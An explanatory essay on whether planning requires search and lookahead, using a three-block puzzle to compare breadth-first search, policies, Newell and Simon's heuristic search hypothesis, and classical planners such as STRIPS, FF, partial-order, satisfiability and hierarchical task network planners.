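# Does planning require search and lookahead?

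## The claim that planning requires looking ahead

Planning is choosing and ordering actions in advance to reach a goal, as when a traveller picks a route or a builder schedules the trades. Artificial intelligence researchers write programs that do something comparable for robots, warehouses and games, and psychologists and neuroscientists study planning in people and other animals. Many people in these fields think a system plans by working through possible sequences of its own actions, finding out where each would lead, and picking among them. In AI, this view owes much to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed that intelligent systems solve problems by heuristic search. If the view is right, a system that does none of this is not planning, even if it acts well.

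This view combines several requirements, and people who accept some of them often reject others. The requirements are easier to separate in a puzzle small enough to solve by hand.

### Three blocks

Three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. C sits on A, and B stands by itself. A robot arm can lift one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it, and put it on the table or on another clear block. The task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. Slaney and Thiébaux admit in *Blocks World* that such puzzles have little direct practical significance, but no other example has appeared so often in the AI planning literature since the 1960s.

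Each arrangement of the blocks is a *state*, and moving one block is an *action*. The *goal* is the tower A on B on C. A *model* gives the result of an action without anyone having to carry it out. For example, given the starting arrangement and the action "move C to the table", the model gives the arrangement with all three blocks on the table. In the automated planning textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) write the model as a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that follows when the actor performs action a in state s. γ has no value when the action is impossible, such as pulling A out from under C. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions. It solves the problem if applying γ to its actions in order, from the initial state, ends in a goal state.

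In the classical form of the problem, there are finitely many states, nothing changes unless the actor acts, every action has one predictable result, the actor always knows the current state, and only the order of events matters, not their timing. The three blocks meet all these conditions, but few real situations do. A plan counts as a solution if it ends at the goal, even if someone found it by a lucky guess.

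Search is one way to come by a plan. *State-space search* generates the states that actions lead to, step by step, until a goal state appears. Breadth-first search, its simplest form, takes every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements: one with everything on the table, six with a pair and a single block, and six towers. The search reaches them in this order:

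| Moves from start | New arrangements |
|---|---|
| 0 | C on A, with B apart |
| 1 | all three on the table; C on B, with A apart; B on C on A |
| 2 | A on B, with C apart; A on C, with B apart; B on A, with C apart; B on C, with A apart; A on C on B |
| 3 | C on A on B; B on A on C; C on B on A; **A on B on C** |

At the start only B and C are clear, and three moves change the arrangement. The three resulting states allow ten legal moves, five leading to arrangements already found and five to new ones. Those five new states allow 13 moves, nine leading to old arrangements and four to new ones, including the goal. Tracing the path back from the goal gives the plan of moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. No shorter plan exists, because the search had already covered every state within two moves of the start. There are 31 sequences of three legal moves from the start, and only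 this one reaches the goal.

A *heuristic* is a quick estimate of how good a state is or how far it is from the goal, and a program can use one to try promising states first. An obvious heuristic counts how many of the two conditions, A on B and B on C, a state leaves unmet. The starting state scores 2. Moving C to the table or onto B leaves the score at 2. Moving B onto C lowers it to 1, so a search guided by this count goes there first, but the only legal move from there is to take B off again. Planning researchers call the puzzle the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, because programs of the early 1970s that pursued the two conditions one at a time failed on it.

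A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation directly to an action. A short policy is enough for this goal. If C is on the table and both B and C are clear, the arm puts B on C. If B is on C, C is on the table, and A and B are both clear, it puts A on B. Otherwise it moves the clear block that sits on another block to the table. It stops when the tower is built. An arm that follows this rule reaches A on B on C from any of the 12 other arrangements without predicting the result of any move. From the starting position, it makes the same three moves that the search found.

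### Six conditions in one requirement

The *lookahead requirement* is the claim that a system plans only if, before acting, it simulates possible sequences of its own actions and chooses among them by comparing their outcomes. This requirement combines six conditions. A robot that runs the breadth-first search and then carries out the result meets all six, while the robot with the policy meets none. A system can also meet some of the conditions but not others.

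- *Prediction*: the system has a model from which it, or someone inspecting it, could derive the results of its actions. The robot with the policy lacks this, since nothing in its three rules yields the arrangement that a move would produce.
- *Simulation*: the system steps through future states before acting. A program would lack this if it knew the rules of the blocks world but reasoned only about what must precede what (C has to leave A before A can move, B has to be on C before A goes on B) and put the moves in order without generating a single arrangement.
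- *Comparison*: the system evaluates more than one candidate course of action. Someone who thinks of one sequence, checks that it works and carries it out has compared nothing.
- *Explicitness*: an observer can pick out the future states and the candidates as separate items, inside the system or in its output. A neural network might choose the right block every time while no part of its activity stood for any particular later arrangement.
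- *Timing*: the lookahead happens when the system makes the choice, not earlier. A robot lacks this if it ran the search overnight, stored the best move for each arrangement, and in the morning only reads off the answer.
- *Use*: what the lookahead finds determines the choice. A program that prints a complete search tree and then makes the move it would have made anyway fails here.

Some of these depend on others. Simulation needs prediction, because stepping through future states requires some way of deriving them, but a system can have a model and never run it. Comparison needs neither, since a program can rank three moves by stored scores without any information about where they lead. Explicitness is different because it concerns whether an observer could find the lookahead. A system might do everything else on the list in a form that nobody could read.

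The most instructive case is the robot that searched overnight, which met all but one of the conditions several hours early. Its movements in the morning are indistinguishable from those of a robot that searches on the spot, and from those of the robot with the policy, whose rules somebody may have typed in. Anyone who says that only some of these three robots plan is relying on something other than how the blocks move.

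### The requirement in full and in part

Some researchers currently hold the strong form of the requirement. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning in its glossary as deciding by "mentally simulating the future consequences associated with potential courses of action" and then picking the course that "maximizes expected value". This definition includes prediction and simulation, comparison between several courses of action, and use of the results to choose. It is stricter than the lookahead requirement because it also requires maximising. Read literally, it excludes a person who simulates several options and takes the first that is good enough.

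The body of the same review is less strict. It says that simulation that supports planning often takes place while a person deliberates over a choice, but can also take place when a reward arrives or during rest between trials, so planning is not tied to the moment of choice. It also places methods that store long-range predictions about which states tend to follow which on a continuum with step-by-step simulation, where the difference is how coarse the steps are. It even allows that some tasks may require planning but not tree search, which is the exploration of a branching structure of possible actions. All of this is hard to fit under the glossary entry, which is probably better read as a description of the standard case than as a strict boundary.

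Ghallab and his co-authors are similarly loose about the requirement. They say planning relies on a predictive model together with "a search over alternative options", and they call it a look-ahead process, in contrast to acting, which responds continually to what the actor observes. This account includes prediction, simulation and comparison. Yet earlier they describe planning as choosing and organising actions that can achieve a task or a goal, and say that it "usually" involves reasoning on abstract models, which makes such reasoning typical of planning but not a condition for it. They also describe actors that plan only as far as some cutoff, perform an action or two, and plan again, so the lookahead need not extend to the goal, and the requirement leaves open how far ahead a system has to look.

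The planning researcher Patrik Haslum defines planning even more loosely, as "the art and practice of thinking before acting", a line that appears at the start of *Planning 1*, a set of UMBC lecture slides. This definition requires thought to come before action but doesn't specify the kind of thinking. The robot that searched overnight easily meets it.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards how to act, offers a more careful, partial version of the claim. Researchers in the field have usually said that an agent plans at the moment of decision if it consults an explicit model of its world to find the actions with the best long-term results. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent without such a model could plan, which the usual definition would rule out. Their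 definition instead requires that the agent forms plans, that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does. The agent can make its predictions in any way. The definition still covers only planning at the moment of decision, and excludes "background planning", in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy.

They regard their version as close to one from neuroscience, but that one is looser. Mattar and Lengyel (2022) defined planning as selecting actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes". A system could store a score for each action, built up from past rewards, and pick the action with the highest score. Because the scores measure how desirable each action's outcomes have been, the system would satisfy Mattar and Lengyel's wording without simulating anything. It would fail the 2026 glossary entry, even though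 Mattar co-wrote that review too. Two researchers who both say that planning involves evaluating outcomes may therefore disagree about the overnight robot.

### Definition or practical necessity

"Planning requires search" can mean two different things, and a person could accept either one and reject the other. The *constitutive claim* is that planning consists in search, so nothing else could count as planning, however well it worked. The *practical claim* is that hard planning problems can't be solved in practice without search. The 2026 glossary entry expresses the first. The summary at the top of the same article contains a version of the second, that real-world environments "often require" mental simulation for people to make good decisions.

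The practical claim rests on how quickly the number of possibilities grows. Three blocks have 13 arrangements, four have 73, five have 501, and ten have nearly 59 million. With K options at each of N steps, there are K to the power N possible sequences. A variant of tic-tac-toe on a four-by-nine board, one of the examples used by Kuperwajs and colleagues, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which the game is still going. Nobody can write down a good move for each of those, which is the argument for working forward from the current position instead. Exhaustive search is also impossible at that scale, though, and the policy for three blocks shows that a few lines can cover every state without listing any. Mathematics and experiment will have to settle whether equally compact rules exist for harder problems. One system that solved a large range of hard problems without search would refute the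 practical claim.

A system that acts well without looking ahead would not refute the constitutive claim, because a defender could reply that it acts well without planning, as a thermostat keeps a room warm without planning to. To answer, a critic needs a criterion for planning that doesn't depend on how the behaviour is produced. Guez and colleagues proposed one in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They had trained an agent with no explicit model and no explicit simulation, and it did very well in games that seemed to call for planning. They asked whether a definition should rule it out, and chose to test for planning by behaviour, for instance by whether the agent coped with new puzzles after training on few examples, and whether it solved more of them with extra time before its first move. Bush and colleagues studied an agent of the same design, but they also looked inside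 the network, since some other mechanism might produce behaviour that only resembles planning.

Inner processes are harder to observe in people. Kuperwajs and colleagues call planning "inherently unobservable" and say that researchers mostly infer it by fitting computational models to people's choices. If planning is defined by an inner process, it is therefore difficult to establish that a person planned on a given occasion. This is inconvenient for the constitutive claim but isn't an objection to it, because many real processes are hard to observe.

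The claim that planning requires lookahead makes lookahead a necessary condition for planning, but not a sufficient one. A program that forecasts the winner of a match between two strangers by playing out every possible continuation simulates and compares many sequences of actions, but it is not planning the match, because the actions are not its own and it has no move to choose. Lookahead could be sufficient only if it covers the system's own options and determines what the system does.

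Finding a search process in a system is evidence that it plans only to the extent that search is sufficient for planning, and finding none is evidence against planning only if search is necessary. The glossary entry is a definition, so it treats its conditions as both necessary and sufficient. Bush and colleagues state their three conditions as necessary, and their experiments treat them as sufficient too. One could also hold that prediction is necessary but simulation is not, or that every condition except timing is necessary.

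### The awkward cases

For nearly every proposed condition on planning, there is a case that seems to be planning but doesn't seem to meet it. Some programs written for the kind of puzzle above produce correct plans without stepping forward through states, which challenges the claim that planning requires simulation. People and programs also adapt plans that worked before, and may compare few alternatives or none. Systems that use stored values or policies do the lookahead before they need to act. Reactive agents, which respond directly to their surroundings, can behave sensibly with little or no model, so it is doubtful that they even make predictions.

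Human experts are a difficult case for the claim that planning requires looking ahead. Chess masters may owe much of their strength to recognising patterns, though they certainly also calculate, and fire commanders often seem to settle on a course of action without comparing it with another. A neural network may choose well in a single pass from input to output with no visible list of options, which makes it hard to tell whether it considered any. Language models write out alternatives, reject some and go back, but it is unclear whether that text determines the answer.

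## The heuristic search hypothesis of Newell and Simon

The best-known statement of the idea that intelligent systems work by searching is Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, given in October 1975 and published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. In it they proposed two general laws. One is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that general intelligence requires a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, and that any such machine can show general intelligence if it is large enough. A symbol here is a physical pattern that can stand for an object, a process or another pattern. Symbols combine into *symbol structures*, such as equations, descriptions of chess positions or lists of moves.

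In the other law, the *heuristic search hypothesis*, Newell and Simon proposed that such a machine solves problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. The hypothesis doesn't mention action or the future, so it applies to planning only if finding a plan is a kind of problem solving, which is a natural way to see it. In the three-block puzzle, the structures could be arrangements of blocks or lists of moves, and a solution is a list of moves that ends with A on B on C.

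### Why a system would have to search

Newell and Simon begin with a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, in which Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Newell and Simon answer that recognising a solution and producing one are separate abilities. Stating a problem means specifying a *test* that solutions pass and a *generator* that produces candidates. Solving it means generating a candidate that passes, a procedure known as *generate and test*. In chess, checkmate is easy to recognise, but nobody knows a procedure that directly produces a winning strategy, so players generate moves and assess them with rough, often mistaken measures.

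For Newell and Simon, a system has a problem only if its generator doesn't immediately produce a solution, since otherwise it already knows what to do. Its resources are also limited, in the sense that it can do little processing compared with the complexity of its situation. Newell and Simon set aside imaginable machines that could explore every branch of a growing tree in parallel without slowing down, because no real computer or person works like that. They add that a system that can do only a little in any short interval might as well be doing one thing at a time. The system therefore has to produce candidates one after another until one passes the test. Intelligence in a system with limited resources consists in choosing well what to do next, so that good candidates come early.

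The step from limited resources to one thing at a time is the weakest, because a machine can have limited resources and still do many things at once. Newell's own work on chess led to an example, a machine called Hitech. His collaborators John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom recount in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) that he noticed that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can ever arise in chess. In 1958 this was too many to store in advance, but some twenty years later the observation led to Hitech's hardware, which held all of the moves and tested in parallel which of them suited the current position. Hitech still had to search, because the number of positions multiplies with each move ahead and soon exceeds what any fixed amount of parallel hardware can handle, but it could consider many moves at once in each position.

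### Controlling the growth of the tree

Branches multiply just as sequences of actions do, so if each structure leads to B new ones, a tree D steps deep has B^D branches. With ten options at every step, six steps give a million branches, about the size Newell and Simon report for the larger chess trees of the time. With five options, six steps give only 15,625, but the tree passes a million at the ninth step. A more selective generator therefore usually delays the combinatorial explosion without preventing it, so programs also need other ways to guide the search.

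A program growing a search tree has to decide which node to extend next. *Best-first search* picks the node that appears closest to the goal, which in the three-block puzzle could be the one with the fewest unmet conditions. The program also has to decide which action to try from that node. *Means-ends analysis* finds a difference between the current structure and the goal and chooses an action that tends to reduce it.

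Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, built means-ends analysis into the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which they began in 1957. Laird and Rosenbloom explain the method with a traveller who wants to get from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. GPS computes the difference between the present state and the goal, here a distance of more than 2,000 miles. It then selects the operator, or action, that best reduces the difference, most likely a commercial flight. The traveller isn't at the airport and has no ticket, so GPS treats getting to the airport and buying a ticket as new problems and works on them in the same way. It continues until it reaches something the traveller can do immediately, such as walking to the door.

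GPS chooses the flight before working out how the traveller will reach the airport. It compares operators by how well each would reduce the difference, without following each one forward to see where it leads.

Newell and Simon developed GPS partly from recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems. They noticed that people sometimes ignored the details of an axiom, sketched a partial solution, and then went back to fill in the details. They extended GPS to solve a problem at an abstract level first and use the result to guide the detailed solution, and they called this version Planning GPS. So "planning" was also their name for one particular technique, and the original GPS searched without it.

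### Problems that need little search

Newell and Simon's first example of search is solving an algebra problem of the form AX + B = CX + D, such as 7X + 3 = 4X + 15. One could try numbers for X until one works, which they say nobody would call intelligent. A better method compares the equation with the form of a solution, X equals some number, and removes the differences. It subtracts 4X from both sides, leaving 3X + 3 = 15, then subtracts 3, leaving 3X = 12, and then divides by 3 to get X = 4. It uses the differences that remain at each step and the fact that doing the same thing to both sides preserves the solution. It makes no wrong turns and considers no alternatives, but Newell and Simon still count it as search, with a branching factor of one.

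Linear programming is similar. It finds the best mix of quantities when all the constraints are linear. For example, a factory manager might use it to decide how much of each product to make with limited labour and materials. The computation may be long, but the search doesn't branch, and every step is progress towards the solution. Newell and Simon contrast it with scheduling, theorem proving and the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They say a program can seldom avoid searching a tree in these problems. Complexity theory has since made it possible to ask more exactly which planning problems resemble linear programming and which resemble the others.

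They also say there is good evidence that chess grandmasters seldom explore trees of more than 100 branches, while programs sometimes grew trees of a million or more. Grandmasters manage with so few mainly because they consider very few moves at each point, rather than because they look less far ahead. Someone who considered exactly two moves each time would pass 100 branches at the seventh step. Newell and Simon attribute much of a master's skill to on the order of 50,000 stored patterns, which the master recognises on the board and which suggest suitable moves. They write that recognition may substitute for search when a pattern is closely tied to the structure of the problem. They were cautious about this because researchers then had very little experience with programs that stored so many patterns. Later experiments on chess players tested how far it holds.

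Newell and Simon draw a conclusion from the algebra and chess examples that they call "somewhat paradoxical-sounding". Search is fundamental to intelligent problem solving, but the amount of search doesn't measure how much intelligence a system is showing. Something is a problem because it would take a lot of search if the solver lacked the relevant knowledge. A solver who knows enough goes straight towards the goal, and risks a huge search only where that knowledge runs out. Hard problems need either a lot of search or a lot of knowledge, so a system that solves them with hardly any search isn't a counterexample to Newell and Simon's claims.

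Their last example involves almost no search through possible solutions. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 tiles that each cover two adjacent squares will cover it exactly. The problem is whether 31 tiles can cover the 62 squares that remain after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. Trying every arrangement would take what Newell and Simon call "(literally) heavenly patience". But the two missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so the 31 tiles cannot cover the board.

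They then suggest that the solver may still be searching, but through possible ways of representing the problem instead of possible coverings. They offer this tentatively, and call the discovery of representations largely unexplored territory. It is a reasonable hypothesis about how people come to notice the colours, and researchers could look for signs that solvers try and reject other descriptions first. But it is too easy as a general defence, because if any solution without search just shows that the search happened somewhere else, no observation could count against the heuristic search hypothesis. It also doesn't show that planning requires lookahead, because someone deciding whether to think about squares or colours isn't simulating the consequences of possible actions.

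### Whether this kind of search looks ahead

In the algebra example, 3X + 3 = 15 is another way of writing the original equation, not a future situation that the solver could bring about. Cryptarithmetic, one of the puzzles Newell and Simon used to study how people think, is similar. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit, and the states are partial assignments of digits to letters. Laird and Rosenbloom describe one person who was told that D is 5, concluded that T is 0, and then considered whether R might be 7, which would make L 3 and G either 1 or 2. This person was working out the arithmetical consequences of a possibility, not predicting future events.

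When the structures do represent situations that actions lead to, generating them is lookahead, or at least part of it. If the robot with the policy in the three-block puzzle applies its rules to the real blocks, it isn't searching in Newell and Simon's sense, because it generates no symbol structures. If it instead applies the same rules to an internal description of the blocks, updates the description after each move, and prints the resulting list of three moves, it is searching, with B equal to one, because it generates and modifies symbol structures until it has a solution. It is also simulating future states, but it never compares two courses of action, so it would still fail the lookahead requirement.

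Chess is the case in the lecture that best fits the lookahead requirement, and Newell and Simon note in a parenthesis that search in chess serves to evaluate proposed solutions rather than generate them. A player can list the legal moves without any search, but can't directly test which of them is good, since checkmate may be dozens of moves away. Following each move through the opponent's replies gives a rough answer, so lookahead in chess is part of the test. In the three-block puzzle, a quick check shows whether the goal is in place, and search produces the plan.

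Many people think of chess when they think of planning, and chess combines prediction, simulation and comparison. The heuristic search hypothesis covers both chess and algebra, so it can't require everything that is true of chess.

### Trading knowledge against search

Newell developed the relation between knowledge and search in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, where he described a trade-off between *preparation*, having the answer ready, and *deliberation*, working it out on the spot. Two systems may perform equally well even if one stores many rules and examines few situations while the other stores few rules and examines millions. Preparation takes work beforehand and helps only if similar situations come up again, while deliberation takes time at the moment of choice.

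Computer chess suggests that an enormous amount of search can make up for a lot of missing knowledge. In 1975 Newell and Simon thought brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess, although they knew of no theoretical reason it couldn't work. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also had plenty of chess knowledge built in, but it examined vastly more positions than any grandmaster does.

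Soar, a program that Newell developed with Laird and Rosenbloom, converts deliberation into preparation automatically. When its stored rules don't determine what to do next, it treats the impasse as a new problem to solve and saves the result as a rule. Its designers call this *chunking*. They tested it by rebuilding part of R1, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer systems. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, the new version had deep knowledge of the task that was general but took a lot of computation to use, and chunking compiled it into efficient, shallow knowledge. When a similar case came up, the program could then apply a rule instead of solving a problem, much like the robot that searched overnight.

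Newell also used the word "search" for memory. He distinguished *problem search*, which constructs new states, from *knowledge search*, which looks through the system's stored knowledge for something that applies. By this definition, a chess master who recognises a position is also searching. But finding a stored pattern doesn't involve working out what would happen after a move, so search in this sense can occur without lookahead.

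Soar is weaker evidence about how people think than about what programs can do. Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, presented it as an example of what a single theory of the mind could look like, and said that cognitive science needed several such attempts. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) argues that Newell does not adequately answer the problem of irrelevant specification, which affects psychological theories written as programs. Such a program needs many details that the theory doesn't specify, so when it matches human behaviour, it is hard to tell which parts explain the match. Soar's reliance on problem search may not be one of them.

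### What the hypothesis supports

Of the six conditions, Newell and Simon give the most support to explicitness. They take both candidates and solutions to be symbol structures, and they require these to be patterns that last until the system changes or deletes them. An observer who knew the code could pick them out. This explicitness comes from their first law, about symbols, and would hold even if the system never searched.

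The hypothesis also supports use, because the system's answer is whichever structure passed the test. It supports prediction when the problem is to find a plan, because testing a plan before carrying it out requires deriving what its actions would do. It doesn't support comparison, because a generator whose first plan is correct has considered only one. It doesn't support simulation either, because a program can build and revise a list of moves, checking that earlier moves make each one possible, without generating the arrangements in between. Some later planners work this way.

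Newell and Simon would say that a system that can produce the answer from memory has no problem to solve. It follows from this definition of "problem" that search always happens when a system faces one. The definition does not settle whether a system that recalls a good plan is planning.

Newell and Simon present the hypothesis as an empirical law, based on twenty years of experience with programs and not derived from other premises. Part of it is true by definition, though. If solving a problem means generating something that passes a test, then every system that solves a problem has generated something. Only evidence can show whether the system does this with symbols, step by step, guided by information about the problem. The programs showed that this method works on puzzles, games and some professional tasks. They couldn't show that nothing else would work, particularly since, as Newell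 and Simon acknowledge, the study of problem solving in AI's first decade was almost entirely the study of search.

The lecture compares laws of this type to the germ theory of disease, which has many exceptions. Newell and Simon write that germ theory gives researchers a particular kind of cause to look for but "does not insist that we will always find it". If the heuristic search hypothesis is like that, a planner that didn't search would be an exception to it but still a planner, so the hypothesis can't establish the constitutive claim. They also write that symbol systems "must use heuristic search to solve problems", which sounds stricter. But their reason is that such systems have limited processing resources, which is an argument for the practical claim.

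## Classical planners that do not simulate states forward

The heuristic search hypothesis is compatible with a program that works out a list of moves without generating the arrangements in between. AI researchers have written many such programs, and a particular way of describing actions made them possible. Fikes and Nilsson introduced it in *STRIPS* (1971), which presented the planning program of that name for Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI.

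### Actions as lists of facts

A planner in the STRIPS style describes a situation as a set of facts. At the start of the three-block puzzle, C is on A, A and B are on the table, and B and C are clear. Any fact missing from the set is false. An action has a *precondition*, which lists the facts that must hold before it, an *add list* of facts that it makes true, and a *delete list* of facts that it makes false. Moving C from A to the table looks like this:

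- precondition: C is on A, C is clear
- add list: C is on the table, A is clear
- delete list: C is on A

If s is the current set of facts, the set after action a is (s − Delete(a)) ∪ Add(a). Facts that the action doesn't mention stay the same, so the description of moving C can leave out B.

This rule compactly describes the model γ, and a program can use it to step forward from one state to the next. If the plan needs A to be clear at some point, the program can also look through the add lists for an action that clears A, without knowing what the rest of the table will look like then. It couldn't do this if each arrangement were represented only by a label, such as "state 7", instead of a set of facts.

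### Why textbooks call thinking ahead "search"

The most widely used AI textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. According to the study notes *Solving Problems by Searching*, its third chapter describes an agent that may need to plan ahead when the right action is not immediately obvious. The agent considers a sequence of actions that leads to a goal state, a computation the book calls search. Before acting in the real world, it "simulates sequences of actions in its model" until it finds one that reaches the goal. This description comes close to making lookahead a requirement for planning.

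Other reference works also treat planning as a branch of search. Cohen intended *Planning and Problem Solving*, a chapter of *The Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, to extend the handbook's earlier chapter on search.

Russell and Norvig's third chapter is about agents that treat each state as an indivisible whole. They reserve the name "planning agents" for agents that represent the separate facts within a state, as STRIPS does. Their chapter *Classical Planning* defines planning as devising a plan of action to achieve one's goals, and presents stepping through states as one of several ways to do it. Taking the book's account of thinking ahead as its definition of planning therefore applies that account more widely than the book does.

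Another textbook's chapter *Searching for Solutions* makes the stronger claim that searching is "a necessary part of solving problems", because for some problems nobody knows an efficient way to find solutions. This argument rests on worst-case difficulty, which varies a lot between planning problems. The chapter defines searching as looking in an internal representation for a path to a goal, and the points along that path could be either future states of the world or unfinished plans.

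### Forward planners

*Forward planners* search through states and literally simulate actions. Hoffmann and Nebel's *The FF Planning System* describes a program that starts from the initial state, applies the possible actions to it, and estimates how far each resulting state is from the goal. FF makes this estimate by solving an easier version of the puzzle in which actions have no delete lists. Every fact then stays true once it has become true, so C can be on the table and still on A.

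From the starting position, the easier puzzle takes three moves: C off A, B onto C, and A onto B. Moving C to the table first lowers the estimate to two. Moving C onto B leaves it at three, because C must then come off B. Moving B onto C also leaves it at three, because B must come off C again before C can come off A. FF therefore moves C to the table, avoiding the mistake that comes from simply counting unmet goal conditions. Putting B on C then lowers the estimate to one, and putting A on B lowers it to zero.

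FF was the most successful automatic planner at a planning competition in 2000. LAMA, which led the 2008 competition among planners that don't have to find the shortest plan, also searches forward. It uses FF's estimate and a count of *landmarks*, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the three-block puzzle, "A is clear" is a landmark.

Russell and Norvig write that from around 1961 until around 1998, planning researchers assumed forward search was too inefficient to be practical. They give the example of ten airports, each with five planes and twenty pieces of cargo, where the task is to move all the cargo at one airport to another. The obvious solution has 41 steps: load the twenty pieces onto one plane, fly it, and unload them. But a typical state allows about 2,000 actions, so a search to that depth without a good estimate of the remaining distance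 to the goal faces about 2,000^41 nodes, a number with 136 digits. Good automatic estimates later made forward search practical, in planners such as FF and LAMA. In the decades before that, many researchers worked on planners that did not simulate states forward.

One alternative was to work backwards from the goal. In the three-block puzzle, the last move could be A onto B. Before that move, A has to be clear and on the table, and B has to be clear and already on C. If the move before that is B onto C, then A, B and C all have to be clear, with A and B on the table. If the move before that takes C off A, everything it needs is true at the start. The program has still derived a sequence of situations, but in reverse order, and each is only a list of the facts that the rest of the plan depends on. This is close enough to forward simulation that someone could reasonably decide the direction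 doesn't matter. The planners that follow are harder to count as a form of simulation.

### Building a plan out of order

A *partial-order planner* searches through incomplete plans. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* represents a partial plan as a set of actions, constraints on their order, constraints on which objects they involve, and *causal links*. A causal link records that one action makes true a fact that another action needs. For example, moving C off A makes A clear, and moving A onto B needs A to be clear, so a causal link for "A is clear" joins the two moves. An action that could come between two linked actions and make the fact false is a *threat*, and the planner has to order it before the first action or after the second.

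For the three-block puzzle, the planner begins with a dummy action for the start, which makes all the initial facts true, and a dummy action for the end, which needs A on B and B on C. It could then proceed like this:

| Step | Addition to the plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move B from the table to C | The end needs B on C |
| 2 | Causal links from the start to this move | It needs B and C clear and B on the table, which are true at the start |
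| 3 | Move A from the table to B | The end needs A on B |
| 4 | B moves before A | A on top of B would stop B from being clear when it has to move |
| 5 | Move C from A to the table | A has to be clear before it moves |
| 6 | C moves before B | B on top of C would stop C from being clear when it has to move |

The remaining preconditions are true at the start, so the plan is complete. It moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The planner found the first move last, and it never worked out an arrangement of the blocks. It used its model only to check which facts each action needs, adds and deletes.

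The planner still searches, because some of the additions are choices. At step 5, it could also have cleared A by moving C onto B. That would cover B, so C would have to move after B. But B's move covers C, so C would also have to move before B. No order satisfies both constraints, so the planner would go back and try moving C to the table.

In this puzzle the constraints fix the order of every action, but often they don't. Russell and Norvig give the example of a car with a flat tyre on the axle and a spare in the boot. The finished plan is to take out the spare and take off the flat, in either order, and then fit the spare. After one action, either the spare or the flat will be on the ground, and the plan does not determine which. So the planner can't have stepped through the future states, because it finished without determining what they would be.

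Partial-order planners were central to the field in the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers thought they were the best way to handle problems that divide into independent parts. By 2000, forward planners had overtaken them on fully automated classical problems. Russell and Norvig report that engineers still used partial-order planners for tasks such as operating spacecraft and Mars rovers, partly because human operators found the plans easier to check before uploading them. A definition of planning that requires lookahead could therefore exclude some of the best-known planners in AI.

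### Planning as a logical formula

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed a more radical change in 1992. They translated "there is a plan of length n" into a logical formula that is true under some assignment of true or false to its variables exactly when such a plan exists. They gave the formula to a *satisfiability solver*, a general-purpose program that looks for such an assignment and has no information about blocks, actions or time.

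For the three-block puzzle with n = 3, there is a variable for each fact at each of four times, from time 0 (the start) to time 3 (after the last move), and a variable for each possible move at each of three steps. With 12 facts and 18 moves, that makes 102 variables. The formula joins a large number of conditions, all of which have to be true together. Three of them are:

- A is on B at time 3.
- Either B does not move from the table to C at step 2, or C is clear at time 1.
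- Either A is not clear at time 1, or A is clear at time 0, or a block moves off A at step 1.

The first is part of the goal and the second is a precondition. The third prevents A from becoming clear unless a move clears it. Others describe the starting position and prevent two moves at the same step. The 102 variables have about 5 × 10³⁰ possible assignments, and only one makes the whole formula true, because only one sequence of three moves reaches the goal. The move variables that are true in that assignment give the plan. To be sure the plan is the shortest, the planner first tries n = 0, 1 and 2, and the solver shows that those formulas can't be true.

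The solver can assign the variables in any order, so it can work out the last move before it settles either of the earlier ones. A isn't clear at time 0, so it can't move at step 1. If A moved onto B at step 2, B would have to move onto C at step 1 or step 3. But B can't move at step 3 with A on top of it, and if B moved onto C at step 1, C couldn't move off A, so A couldn't move at step 2. So A must move onto B at step 3.

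Solvers that use random search are even further from simulation. *Automatic SAT-compilation of planning problems* (Ernst, Millstein and Weld, 1997), which examined eight ways of writing such formulas, built on results from these solvers. A solver of this kind gives every variable a random value, then flips values one at a time, trying to reach an assignment that meets all the conditions. Most of the assignments it passes through don't describe any possible course of events. In some of them, C is in two places at once or a block moves without anything moving it.

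Kautz writes in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability* that when planning as satisfiability was introduced in 1992, it served mainly to generate interesting problems for solvers and seemed impractical for planning. By 1996 it was competitive with other planners. A few years later, heuristic search seemed so much better that many researchers dismissed the earlier success as a fluke, and they were surprised when the satisfiability planner Satplan then won a competition. Satplan was among the top planners for finding shortest plans in both the 2004 and 2006 competitions.

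### Breaking tasks into subtasks

A *hierarchical task network planner* starts from a task and uses *methods*, usually written by a person, to break it into smaller tasks until only actions remain. One method for building a tower could be to get C onto the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. A method for putting one block on another could be to clear both blocks and then make the move. To clear a block, the planner clears the block on top of it and moves that block to the table, or does nothing if there isn't one.

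With these methods, the planner never has more than one option as it solves the three-block puzzle. Russell and Norvig note that building from the bottom up solves any blocks-world problem without backtracking, though the plan isn't always the shortest. Whoever wrote the methods has already made most of the decisions, so the program's work is much like running a subroutine. In practice, tasks usually have several methods, and the planner chooses among them and backtracks if one fails. The number of choices depends on how much was decided when the methods were written.

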